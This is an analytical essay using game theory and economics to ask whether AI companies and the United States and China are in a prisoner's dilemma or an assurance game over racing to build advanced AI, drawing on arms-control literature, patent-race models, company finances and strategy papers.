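Cheap talk is communication that doesn't bind the sender or directly change anyone's payoff. It can help in an assurance game even though every player has a reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) models two governments that almost certainly prefer mutual disarmament, but each has a small chance of being a type that always arms. Without communication, an arms race can be certain even if that chance is tiny. If the governments can exchange messages and the chance is small enough, the probability of an arms race can fall almost to zero.

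Their simplified example has three types of government. A "very tough" government always arms. A "normal" one arms only if it is almost sure that the other will. A "fairly tough" one wants to do whatever the other does. The very tough and normal governments both send a conciliatory message, because they mainly want to stop the other from arming. The fairly tough government sends an aggressive message, which makes the other more likely to arm but removes the uncertainty about what it will do. So the most peaceful and most dangerous types send the same conciliatory message, while the aggressive message comes from a type that would match the other's restraint. Calls for a slowdown from AI companies could likewise come both from companies that would slow down if others did and from companies that would race regardless. Belligerent statements from a government do not prove that it would exploit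 a treaty.

Baliga and Sjöström find both sincere and deceptive conciliatory messages in the history of arms control. In 1912, Britain sincerely tried to avert a naval race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, which Germany rejected. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, but Hitler was signing treaties he did not intend to keep. The British government worried about this but decided the agreement was worth the risk.

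A message is more reliable if the sender has something to lose. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends pledges that would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. But accepting a loss does not always show which game the sender is in. Suppose a signal that imposes a loss upfront would persuade the rival to hold back. With the standard payoffs, a player in an assurance game would then hold back too and get 4 instead of 2. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would race and also get 4 instead of 2. Either would accept a loss of up to 2 to send the signal, so an upfront loss separates them only if mutual restraint is worth more to the first player than exploiting the rival is to the second.

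A large enough penalty for breaking a promise of restraint makes the promise credible, because it turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But players in either game would accept the penalty, since they prefer mutual restraint to a race, so their acceptance is not evidence of which game they were in.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest expect signals that only convey information to have difficulty doing this, since an aggressive government could pay for them, wait until AI gave it overwhelming power, and then break its word. A sum that looks large today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. And a sincere government can be replaced, or change its aims as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest think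 credible reassurance is easier if rivals are uncertain whether such dominance is possible, because small increases in trust may then be enough.

Companies have similar difficulties. DigiconAsia reports criticism that Anthropic softened an earlier pledge to stop development if safety could not keep up. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised two months earlier. Neither company incurred a penalty set in advance. A weakened promise is evidence that it was easy to break, but it does not show whether the company gave way to temptation or to fear of its rivals.

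### Could a slowdown simply be good for business?

A company may prefer R to P for reasons unrelated to safety. Olson reports that David Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could lock in their lead. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, warn that regulatory capture by AI companies could hinder goals such as safety and transparency. If the companies aim to lock in their lead, they want a rule that lets them spend less on the race and keeps newcomers out.

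This motive fits a prisoner's dilemma well. Members of a cartel profit from limiting output together, but each profits more by expanding while the others comply, so they want someone else to enforce the limit. A company seeking a cartel would therefore make the same request for binding rules as a company that fears a disaster but would race ahead if its rivals held back. Even if the capture explanation is right, the company may be sincere. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Olson, thought Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

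The terms a company accepts reveal more about its motives than its request does. A company that mainly fears a disaster should accept rules that burden it more than they burden its smaller rivals, and even a slowdown that lets them catch up, while a company protecting its position should refuse. Amodei's essay promises extra time for safety without sacrificing commercial advantage, so it doesn't show whether his company would accept such terms. Refusing them would not prove that a company is protecting its position, because a company that considers its rivals reckless has a safety reason to stay ahead of them.

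Competition law also makes a failure to agree harder to interpret. US regulators opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026. In a comment to them, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, wrote that the central question is whether a collaboration harms consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. An agreement to build less capable AI could look like that kind of harm. Companies may therefore fail to agree on a slowdown because they fear lawsuits, so their failure is poor evidence that T is above R.

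### Mixed players and private beliefs

The AI race may be a prisoner's dilemma for some decision-makers and an assurance game for others. In a later paper, Baliga and Sjöström divide decision-makers into those who are peaceful whatever the other side does, those who are aggressive whatever it does, and moderates whose best choice depends on what they expect the other side to do. People differ in the same way in the laboratory. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that participants who chose the risky, cooperative option in a stag hunt were also more likely to cooperate in repeated games, which suggests that some people are better at tolerating uncertainty about what others will do.

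The tests therefore apply to one player at a time. If five companies passed the restraint test, an observer might be 86 percent sure that each was in an assurance game. The chance that all five were would still be just under half, assuming the cases were independent. The observer would learn little about Meta or DeepSeek from good evidence about Anthropic, and one company that would race regardless can keep the others racing.

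Public statements may also hide private beliefs. A chief executive may exaggerate the danger to attract attention or favourable rules, or play it down before a share sale. If the chief executive exaggerates, the company may be in a prisoner's dilemma even though its public estimate of the danger implies an assurance game. Outsiders can learn more from decisions that the company did not make for an audience, such as how it divides its computing power between safety and new capabilities, or which internal warnings have delayed a project. An evaluator embedded in the company could see these decisions, even if it could publish only part of them.

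### What a unilateral delay shows

In both games, a player that knows its rival is racing does better by racing too, because the payoff when both race (P) is higher than the payoff from holding back alone (S). A company that delays anyway, as Anthropic did with its newest model in November, is either in a different situation or expects to gain something from the delay.

The company may now think its next system is so dangerous that coming second is better than continuing at full speed. The game would then be Chicken, or one in which holding back is dominant. The company may have a large enough lead that a short delay would do it almost no harm. It may be holding back in the hope that others will follow, which is reasonable in an assurance game if its confidence that they will is above the threshold, and it should then resume if they don't. Or the delay may have an ordinary cause, such as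 a chip shortage or a technical fault, which the company presents as caution.

A delay should change an observer's mind more when the side that delays gives up more. Suppose the observer puts 45 percent on a prisoner's dilemma, 45 percent on an assurance game, and 10 percent on a third game in which holding back can be best against a racing rival. If a long delay with large losses has a 5 percent probability in each of the first two games and 50 percent in the third, observing it raises the third to 53 percent. If the delay is short and the losses are small, so that its probability is 30 percent in each of the first two and still 50 percent in the third, the third rises only to 16 percent. Neither delay changes the odds between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, because it is equally likely in both.

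Delaying a release is weaker evidence than delaying training. DigiconAsia reports that Anthropic held back some of its most advanced models from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks. A company can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, so it may give up revenue without slowing down in the race.

A delay that outsiders can verify creates a chance to observe how rivals respond to a competitor that is holding back. If one of them also slows down without an enforceable agreement, that is evidence that it is in an assurance game. If they all keep racing, that is weaker evidence for a prisoner's dilemma, because each still faces several other companies that have not stopped.

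## Do commercial returns make racing the best choice for an AI company?

An AI company that holds back alone loses sales in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so the loss does not show which game the company is in. The source of the returns from racing matters more, because a joint slowdown would affect each source differently. A faster company can sell to people who did not use AI before, take customers from its rivals, or reach a decisive breakthrough first.

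### Three kinds of return

A better model may let a bank or a software firm do something it could not do before. The company that sells the model earns money from this new use even if its rivals improve just as fast, and a joint slowdown would delay that income for all of them. If the new sales are worth more than the cost of hurrying, each company prefers a general race to a general slowdown, as in the game called deadlock.

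When a company gains market share, its rivals lose the same amount. If all companies speed up together, their shares stay the same and they have spent the extra money for nothing. If they all slowed down, they would keep the same shares and save the money, but they face a prisoner's dilemma because each would gain by speeding up while the others held back.

A decisive breakthrough might be an AI that improves itself so quickly that no other company can catch up. If all companies slow down equally, each keeps the same chance of reaching the breakthrough first, so the return from it also produces a prisoner's dilemma, with a much larger temptation to race. The exception is a breakthrough so dangerous that even the winner would probably regret racing.

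The table gives invented figures for two companies. Racing costs each of them 3, and mutual restraint counts as 0.

| Source of the return | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customers bring a racer 5, whatever its rival does | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Racing is dominant, and both gain from the race |
| A lone racer takes 4 from its rival | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A lone racer gains 2, but its rival loses 6 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −6 | Assurance game |
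| A lone racer's chance of a prize of 100 rises from 50 to 75 percent | 22 | 0 | −3 | −25 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Commercial rivalry can produce an assurance game if falling behind hurts a company more than getting ahead helps it. This could happen if investors abandon the company that falls behind, or if some of its customers go to a third company. Given the payoffs in the table, each company should hold back only if it is at least 75 percent confident that the other will.

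Real companies earn more than one kind of return from racing. Suppose racing earns a company g from new customers, and a company that races alone also takes s from its rival. If g + s is more than the cost of racing, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does. But the companies prefer a race to a joint slowdown only if g alone is more than the cost. If the cost is between g and g + s, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race even though both would earn more by slowing down together.

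A joint slowdown also delays sales rather than eliminating them. If investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, delaying all of a company's profits by one year lowers the company's value by about 9 percent. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December 2026, so the delay would cost its shareholders about $127 billion, not counting any savings on computing. They would break even if the extra year cut the company's chance of being destroyed in a disaster from 10 percent to 1 percent.

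### What the economics of patent races adds

Economists have studied similar contests as patent races, in which several companies pay for research and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) assumed that each company pays upfront. Each company ignores how its spending lowers its rivals' chances, so together they spend more than they would if they shared the profits. In Loury's model, an extra competitor makes each company spend less, because the prize is more likely to go to someone else. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde reworked the model in 1980 so that companies pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. An extra competitor then makes each company spend more.

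A simplified version of Lee and Wilde's model, again with invented numbers, shows how this affects the game. Two companies compete for a prize of 100. A slow company has a 10 percent chance of winning each year and pays 1 a year, while a fast one has a 20 percent chance and pays 6. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the race is worth this much to a company:

(its yearly chance × 100 − its yearly cost) / (its yearly chance + its rival's yearly chance + 0.1)

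If both companies are slow, each gets 9/0.3 = 30, and if both are fast, each gets 14/0.5 = 28. If only one is fast, it gets 35 and its slow rival gets 22.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by being fast whatever its rival does, but both would do better if both were slow. If being fast cost less than 5 a year, the game would be a deadlock, in which both companies do better when both are fast than when both are slow.

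If being fast costs between 8 and 8.75 a year, the companies are in an assurance game, where each does better by being fast only if its rival is fast. A fast rival shortens the race, so a company that hurries pays the higher cost for less time. Paying upfront, as in Loury's model, has the opposite effect. With the same chances and no yearly costs, being fast is worth 16.7 against a slow rival and 15 against a fast one. At an upfront cost of 16, the game is Chicken, where each company does better by being fast only if its rival is slow. AI companies face both kinds of cost, since they rent some computing power as they need it and commit to data centres years ahead.

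In later models, companies can watch each other and respond. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole found that even a small lead can make a rival give up if the rival has no way to overtake. The leader can then work at its own pace. If the rival can leap ahead, the race continues. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap between them narrows.

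The AI companies are close competitors and overtake each other. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 percent and Anthropic's by about 47 percent. In the patent-race models, such a contest would lead to intense spending. But those models have a single prize, whereas several AI companies are earning large sums at once.

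### What the companies earn and spend

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Their combined revenue was about $27 billion, up from roughly $18 billion the previous quarter. Since both grew so fast, most of the money probably comes from new spending on AI, not from each other's customers. That is evidence for the first kind of return, although the two companies count sales through partners differently.

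New sales favour a general race only if they exceed the cost of hurrying. Anthropic came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, even with some costs left out. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue rises from $35 billion to $105 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If cash received is about the same as revenue, OpenAI's spending would rise from $80 billion to $145 billion, or about 93 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

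The large technology companies are spending even more. The four in the table planned $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. The figures for cloud growth and for free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, come from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese report on the October results.

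| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | Does not apply |

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of the cash its business generated, and that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. A European Union fine of $5.2 billion and a growing stock of Google's own AI chips also reduced its cash flow. The credit-rating agency S&P expects the six largest spenders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

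Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to AI companies, so they can profit from a race whoever wins it. Google Cloud kept 36 percent of its revenue as operating profit. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes the three companies at least $269 billion for computing. Their rental business may put them in a deadlock, where they prefer a race to a joint slowdown, even if they would prefer the slowdown as developers of their own models.

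### How commitments can lock companies in

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that some of the company's contracts require it to pay for years, even for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years.

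Such commitments can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game in the table of returns, suppose each company has already committed 2 of the 3 that racing costs. Holding back no longer saves that money, so R falls from 0 to −2 and S from −6 to −8, while T and P stay at −1 and −3. Each company now does better by racing, whatever the other does. Companies that signed contracts because they expected a race may therefore have reason to keep racing even after they come to trust each other. The effect is smaller if they can use the computing power for something else, such as serving existing customers or doing safety research.

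Companies that need money from investors may also find it harder to slow down. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a share offering, which it expects in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that planned listings and falling share prices make a slowdown harder even if the companies sincerely want one. He calls their situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But he describes each company as wanting assurance that the other would not take advantage, which fits an assurance game equally well.

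Anthropic's shareholders cannot simply order it to speed up. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance their financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust with no financial stake will elect most of its directors, and its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. But investors can refuse to lend it money or buy more of its shares, and it needs both loans and share sales to pay for its commitments.

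Shareholders also wouldn't bear all the harm from a disaster. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned them the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. If winning would double a company's value and a disaster would wipe it out, a company that counted only its shareholders' money would race against restrained rivals as long as the risk of disaster was below 50 percent. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity lower, at 10 to 25 percent.

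### What investors expect from a slowdown

Calls for a slowdown in September 2026 gave investors a reason to estimate who would gain or lose from one. On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia closed down 3.3 percent, the chipmaker AMD 4 percent, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML 6 percent, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13 percent. But *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet rose almost 2 percent that morning, Microsoft 1.6 percent and Meta about 1.4 percent.

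Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the large technology companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already had. If so, they would rather slow down together than race, which rules out a deadlock. Nvidia has an interest in the race continuing, because the companies in it are its customers.

Dan Ives, another analyst, thought Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. In that case, Meta's shares may have risen because investors expected it to race while others held back, and the gain would reflect T rather than R. The price rise fits both explanations. Oil prices and interest rates also worried investors that day, and Luria doubted that the companies were really slowing down. SoftBank's shares may have fallen partly because Altman had just said that safety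 concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering.

By October, investors were also growing wary of the race itself. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent after it reported its results, their largest one-day fall since it went public. Meta's shares also fell, which *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) linked to Meta's spending on data centres. If shareholders reward a company for spending less, it loses less by holding back while its rivals keep racing.

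### Do expectations drive the spending?

Executives have often justified their spending by the danger of doing too little. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of doing too little was higher. Both statements imply that the payoff from slowing down alone (S) is far below the payoff when everyone races (P). Even companies that would all prefer to slow down together might therefore need to be nearly certain that their rivals would do the same.

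But neither statement shows what the speaker would do if rivals spent less. Pichai also said that Alphabet could use any surplus capacity elsewhere in its business, which would be a reason to build regardless of what its rivals did.

Google's behaviour before ChatGPT is more informative because it shows a leading company holding back before its rivals moved. Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it as a general product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That month or soon after, Google's leaders told employees that a chatbot that made things up could damage the company's reputation. The New York Times reported in December that management had declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, said of Google that he wanted people to know that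 "we made them dance".

Google's payoffs may have been those of an assurance game. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that an established company gains less than a newcomer from an invention that replaces the established company's profitable product. Chatbots threatened Google's income from search advertising because they answered questions directly. Google's payoff might have been 10 if neither company released a chatbot, 8 if only Google did, 5 if both did, and 3 if only OpenAI did. With these payoffs, Google would do best to match OpenAI, but OpenAI had no search business to protect and gained from moving first.

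ChatGPT also changed beliefs about how much was at stake. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users in two months, so Google learned at the same time that a rival had released a chatbot and that many people wanted one. Google's reversal does not show which discovery mattered more.

Companies also reacted to a rival in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. On 27 January, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, almost $600 billion, apparently because investors thought AI companies would need fewer chips. But within two weeks, Meta confirmed plans to spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, Alphabet announced about $75 billion, and Amazon about $100 billion. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

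The spending plans are weak evidence of a reaction to DeepSeek, because companies had been preparing them for months. Cheaper AI may also attract more users, which would justify more data centres even without a rival. OpenAI's decision to bring releases forward is better evidence, since Altman announced it while discussing DeepSeek. But OpenAI could release finished models sooner without developing new ones faster.

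### How much is a lead worth?

AI companies have struggled to turn a lead into a lasting advantage. OpenAI created the market for chatbots, but Anthropic overtook it in revenue less than four years later. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. Many open-weight models are Chinese and cheap. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said that month that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. The Straits Times lists cheaper models, many of them Chinese, among the competitors Anthropic faced as its growth slowed.

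Customers can also leave easily. Franzen reports that 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and much of its revenue came without a long-term commitment. A company that gets ahead may therefore keep its new customers for only a few months, which lowers T. But a company that stops improving may lose its existing customers just as quickly, which lowers S. If T falls below R, the result is the assurance game in the table of returns.

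OpenAI's difficulties in raising money suggest that falling behind may seriously harm an AI company. After Anthropic passed it in revenue, OpenAI reduced the size of a funding round to $20 billion and gave investors more time to join. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. But OpenAI's losses would worry investors even if it were in first place, so falling behind may not be why it has struggled to raise money.

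Owning part of a rival gives a company another reason not to take its customers. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun. A company that owns a tenth of its rival loses 10 cents on its stake for every dollar of value it takes from that rival. This slightly reduces the incentive to race.

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between released models may understate their lead.

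### What remains unknown about profits

It is unclear how much money AI companies would save by slowing down together. They spend money on computing both to train new models and to run existing ones for customers, and only the training spending would shrink much. If that spending is large, a joint slowdown could make companies far more profitable, but if it is small, they would mainly be giving up growth. A total such as the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 does not show how much went to training.

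A slowdown could also hurt profits by making models more alike. If no company can offer a clearly better model, customers will choose the cheapest, and prices may fall towards the cost of running the models. Companies outside the agreement could then catch up and undercut everyone in it. In that case, R would be lower than a company might expect from its training savings alone.

Investors disagree about how much Anthropic and OpenAI will earn. Anthropic's $1.4 trillion valuation is about 17 times the annualised revenue of $81 billion reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion at the end of September. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

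Shareholders who pay these prices expect years of growth. If they expect it to come from new uses of AI, a joint slowdown would take away some of the growth they paid for. If each company's shareholders expect it to take the market from its rivals, they cannot all be right, because the companies' combined value counts the same customers more than once.

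## Do military stakes make racing the best choice for the United States and China?

The case for states to race rests mainly on security. Its claims are that the most advanced AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that the country in second place would be at the owner's mercy, and that neither country could check whether the other was holding back.

Military stakes make racing the dominant choice only if a country would do better by racing against a rival that had stopped than by stopping too. The danger of coming second doesn't establish this, because it also exists in an assurance game, where each country prefers to stop if the other does. Poor verification makes restraint harder in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma.

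### Would the most advanced AI be decisive?

One of the fullest recent statements of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay from May about where the two countries might stand in two years. Anthropic argues that a government could deploy a model's new military abilities "in weeks, not years". It also expects AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would become a lead in most of the technologies that armies depend on. Its main example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

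James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AI could give any country such power over a nuclear rival. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon argues that AGI would not enable a "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its systems off from outside networks, or find another way to deliver a bomb. He doesn't expect AGI to provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack either, so even a country with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

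A simple calculation supports him. China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2025. If an attack had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.2 percent. An even chance of destroying them all would require almost 99.9 percent reliability against each. But the warheads' losses might not be independent. An attack that disabled China's whole command system could stop every warhead at once, so the case for a decisive advantage depends on AI finding such a shared weakness.

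In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes Anthropic's claim about speed. He found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" is a discussion of weapons development in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. He also cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI, and they had to reorganise their work around supervising it. Ding expects a whole army to need much longer to adapt.

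Ding's history applies better to armies than to hacking. An army has to buy equipment, retrain soldiers and rewrite its plans, while a hacking unit can use a new model on the day it gets it. Ding grants that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development. He points out that defenders gain from the same models. With Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A country with the better model can attack and defend more effectively, but its rival can start repairing its own systems as soon as it has a model of similar quality.

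Anthropic itself rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good, and expects an ongoing contest for advantage. If that is right, a country that races while its rival holds back gains an advantage it must keep renewing, so its payoff, T, is smaller than the word "decisive" suggests.

### What would coming second cost?

Anthropic's fear is partly political. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could remove that need, so Anthropic counts Chinese leadership in AI among the greatest threats to a good outcome. Ding replies that it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He compares the argument to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic.

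Fearon's argument implies a limit to how much coming second could harm American security. If nuclear deterrence holds, the second-place country loses influence and income but can still prevent an invasion. If that raises S from −97 to 0 in the earlier example, the confidence threshold falls from 99 to 67 percent. Fearon worries more that AGI could help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or turn a society against itself. A race would expose both countries to these dangers, whoever won.

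But leaders may not accept Fearon's reasoning. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it may still attack first.

That danger is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They agree that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others, but they conclude that an open bid for it would be a mistake. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a rival to try to stop the project, because the rival would be in danger whether the project's owners kept control of the superintelligence or lost it. The rival would begin by spying and secretly interfering with training, then turn to cyberattacks on power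 and cooling, and as a last resort bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already exists.

Sabotage lowers T, the payoff from racing alone, because a rival may stop the lone racer before it finishes. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, treated as amounts rather than ranks, suppose a sabotaged lone racer gets 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, T falls from 4 to 4 − 3q, which is below R, the payoff when both hold back, once q exceeds one third. If racing is still the better response to a racer, the game is then an assurance game. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can therefore hold the strongest belief in a decisive advantage and still deny that racing is dominant.

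Their plan requires a rival to know when to act, which is hard because AI companies improve their models step by step while serving millions of customers, and no single step marks the start of a bid for dominance. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks this long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do is the main danger, and suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the problem because it makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on transparency as well as speed, but a country that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its progress.

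### Could either side check that the other was holding back?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need special facilities with few other uses, so inspectors can look for them. But civilian and military AI are often identical, and an inspector would have to see a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart.

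AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an article adapted from *The Manhattan Trap*, argues the opposite. It argues that features such as high demand for computing power and electricity would make a superintelligence project hard to hide and would also distinguish it from ordinary AI development. In its view, neither the American nor the Chinese economy relies on superintelligence yet, so giving it up would disrupt neither.

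That was easier to believe in April 2025 than it is now. American companies are building data centres on a vast scale and using the same ones to train new models and to serve customers. A satellite can show that a huge data centre exists, but not whether it is running a chatbot or training a superintelligence. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the chips or to the companies' records.

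Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. They expect companies to join because governments would pay more for approved systems and shut other companies out of their markets. This might make inspections possible, but it would separate military from civilian AI without slowing either. Ding notes that governments could use devices on chips to check how much AI each country is training only if China used chips that contain them, and American export controls encourage China to build its own chips.

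### Is China racing for the most advanced AI?

China's main AI policy prioritises widespread use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" initiative to bring AI into industries across the economy, aiming for an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the initiative also calls for better models and more computing power. The American bank JPMorganChase says the two countries have different theories of how to win. The United States is spending on the best hardware and models, while China emphasises rapid adoption at home, cheap models that are good enough, and technology exports to developing countries.

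Scott Alexander, an American blogger, explains China's strategy, which observers call "fast follow", in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. China expects to need about ten years to catch up in making chips. Until then, it accepts models one or two years behind the American ones and tries to put them into factories, drones and missile systems sooner. A government that expected superintelligence soon would not accept such a delay, because its rival could use those years to get permanently ahead. Alexander concludes that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, except for Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. China's published plans are also evidence that its government is not racing to build AGI.

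Alternatively, China might race if it had the chips. Alexander put the American advantage in total computing power at about ten to one in 2025. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese companies also spend much less. In February 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years, about a quarter of the capital spending that Amazon plans for 2026 alone. But low spending alone doesn't show whether a country has chosen to hold back or has no chips to buy.

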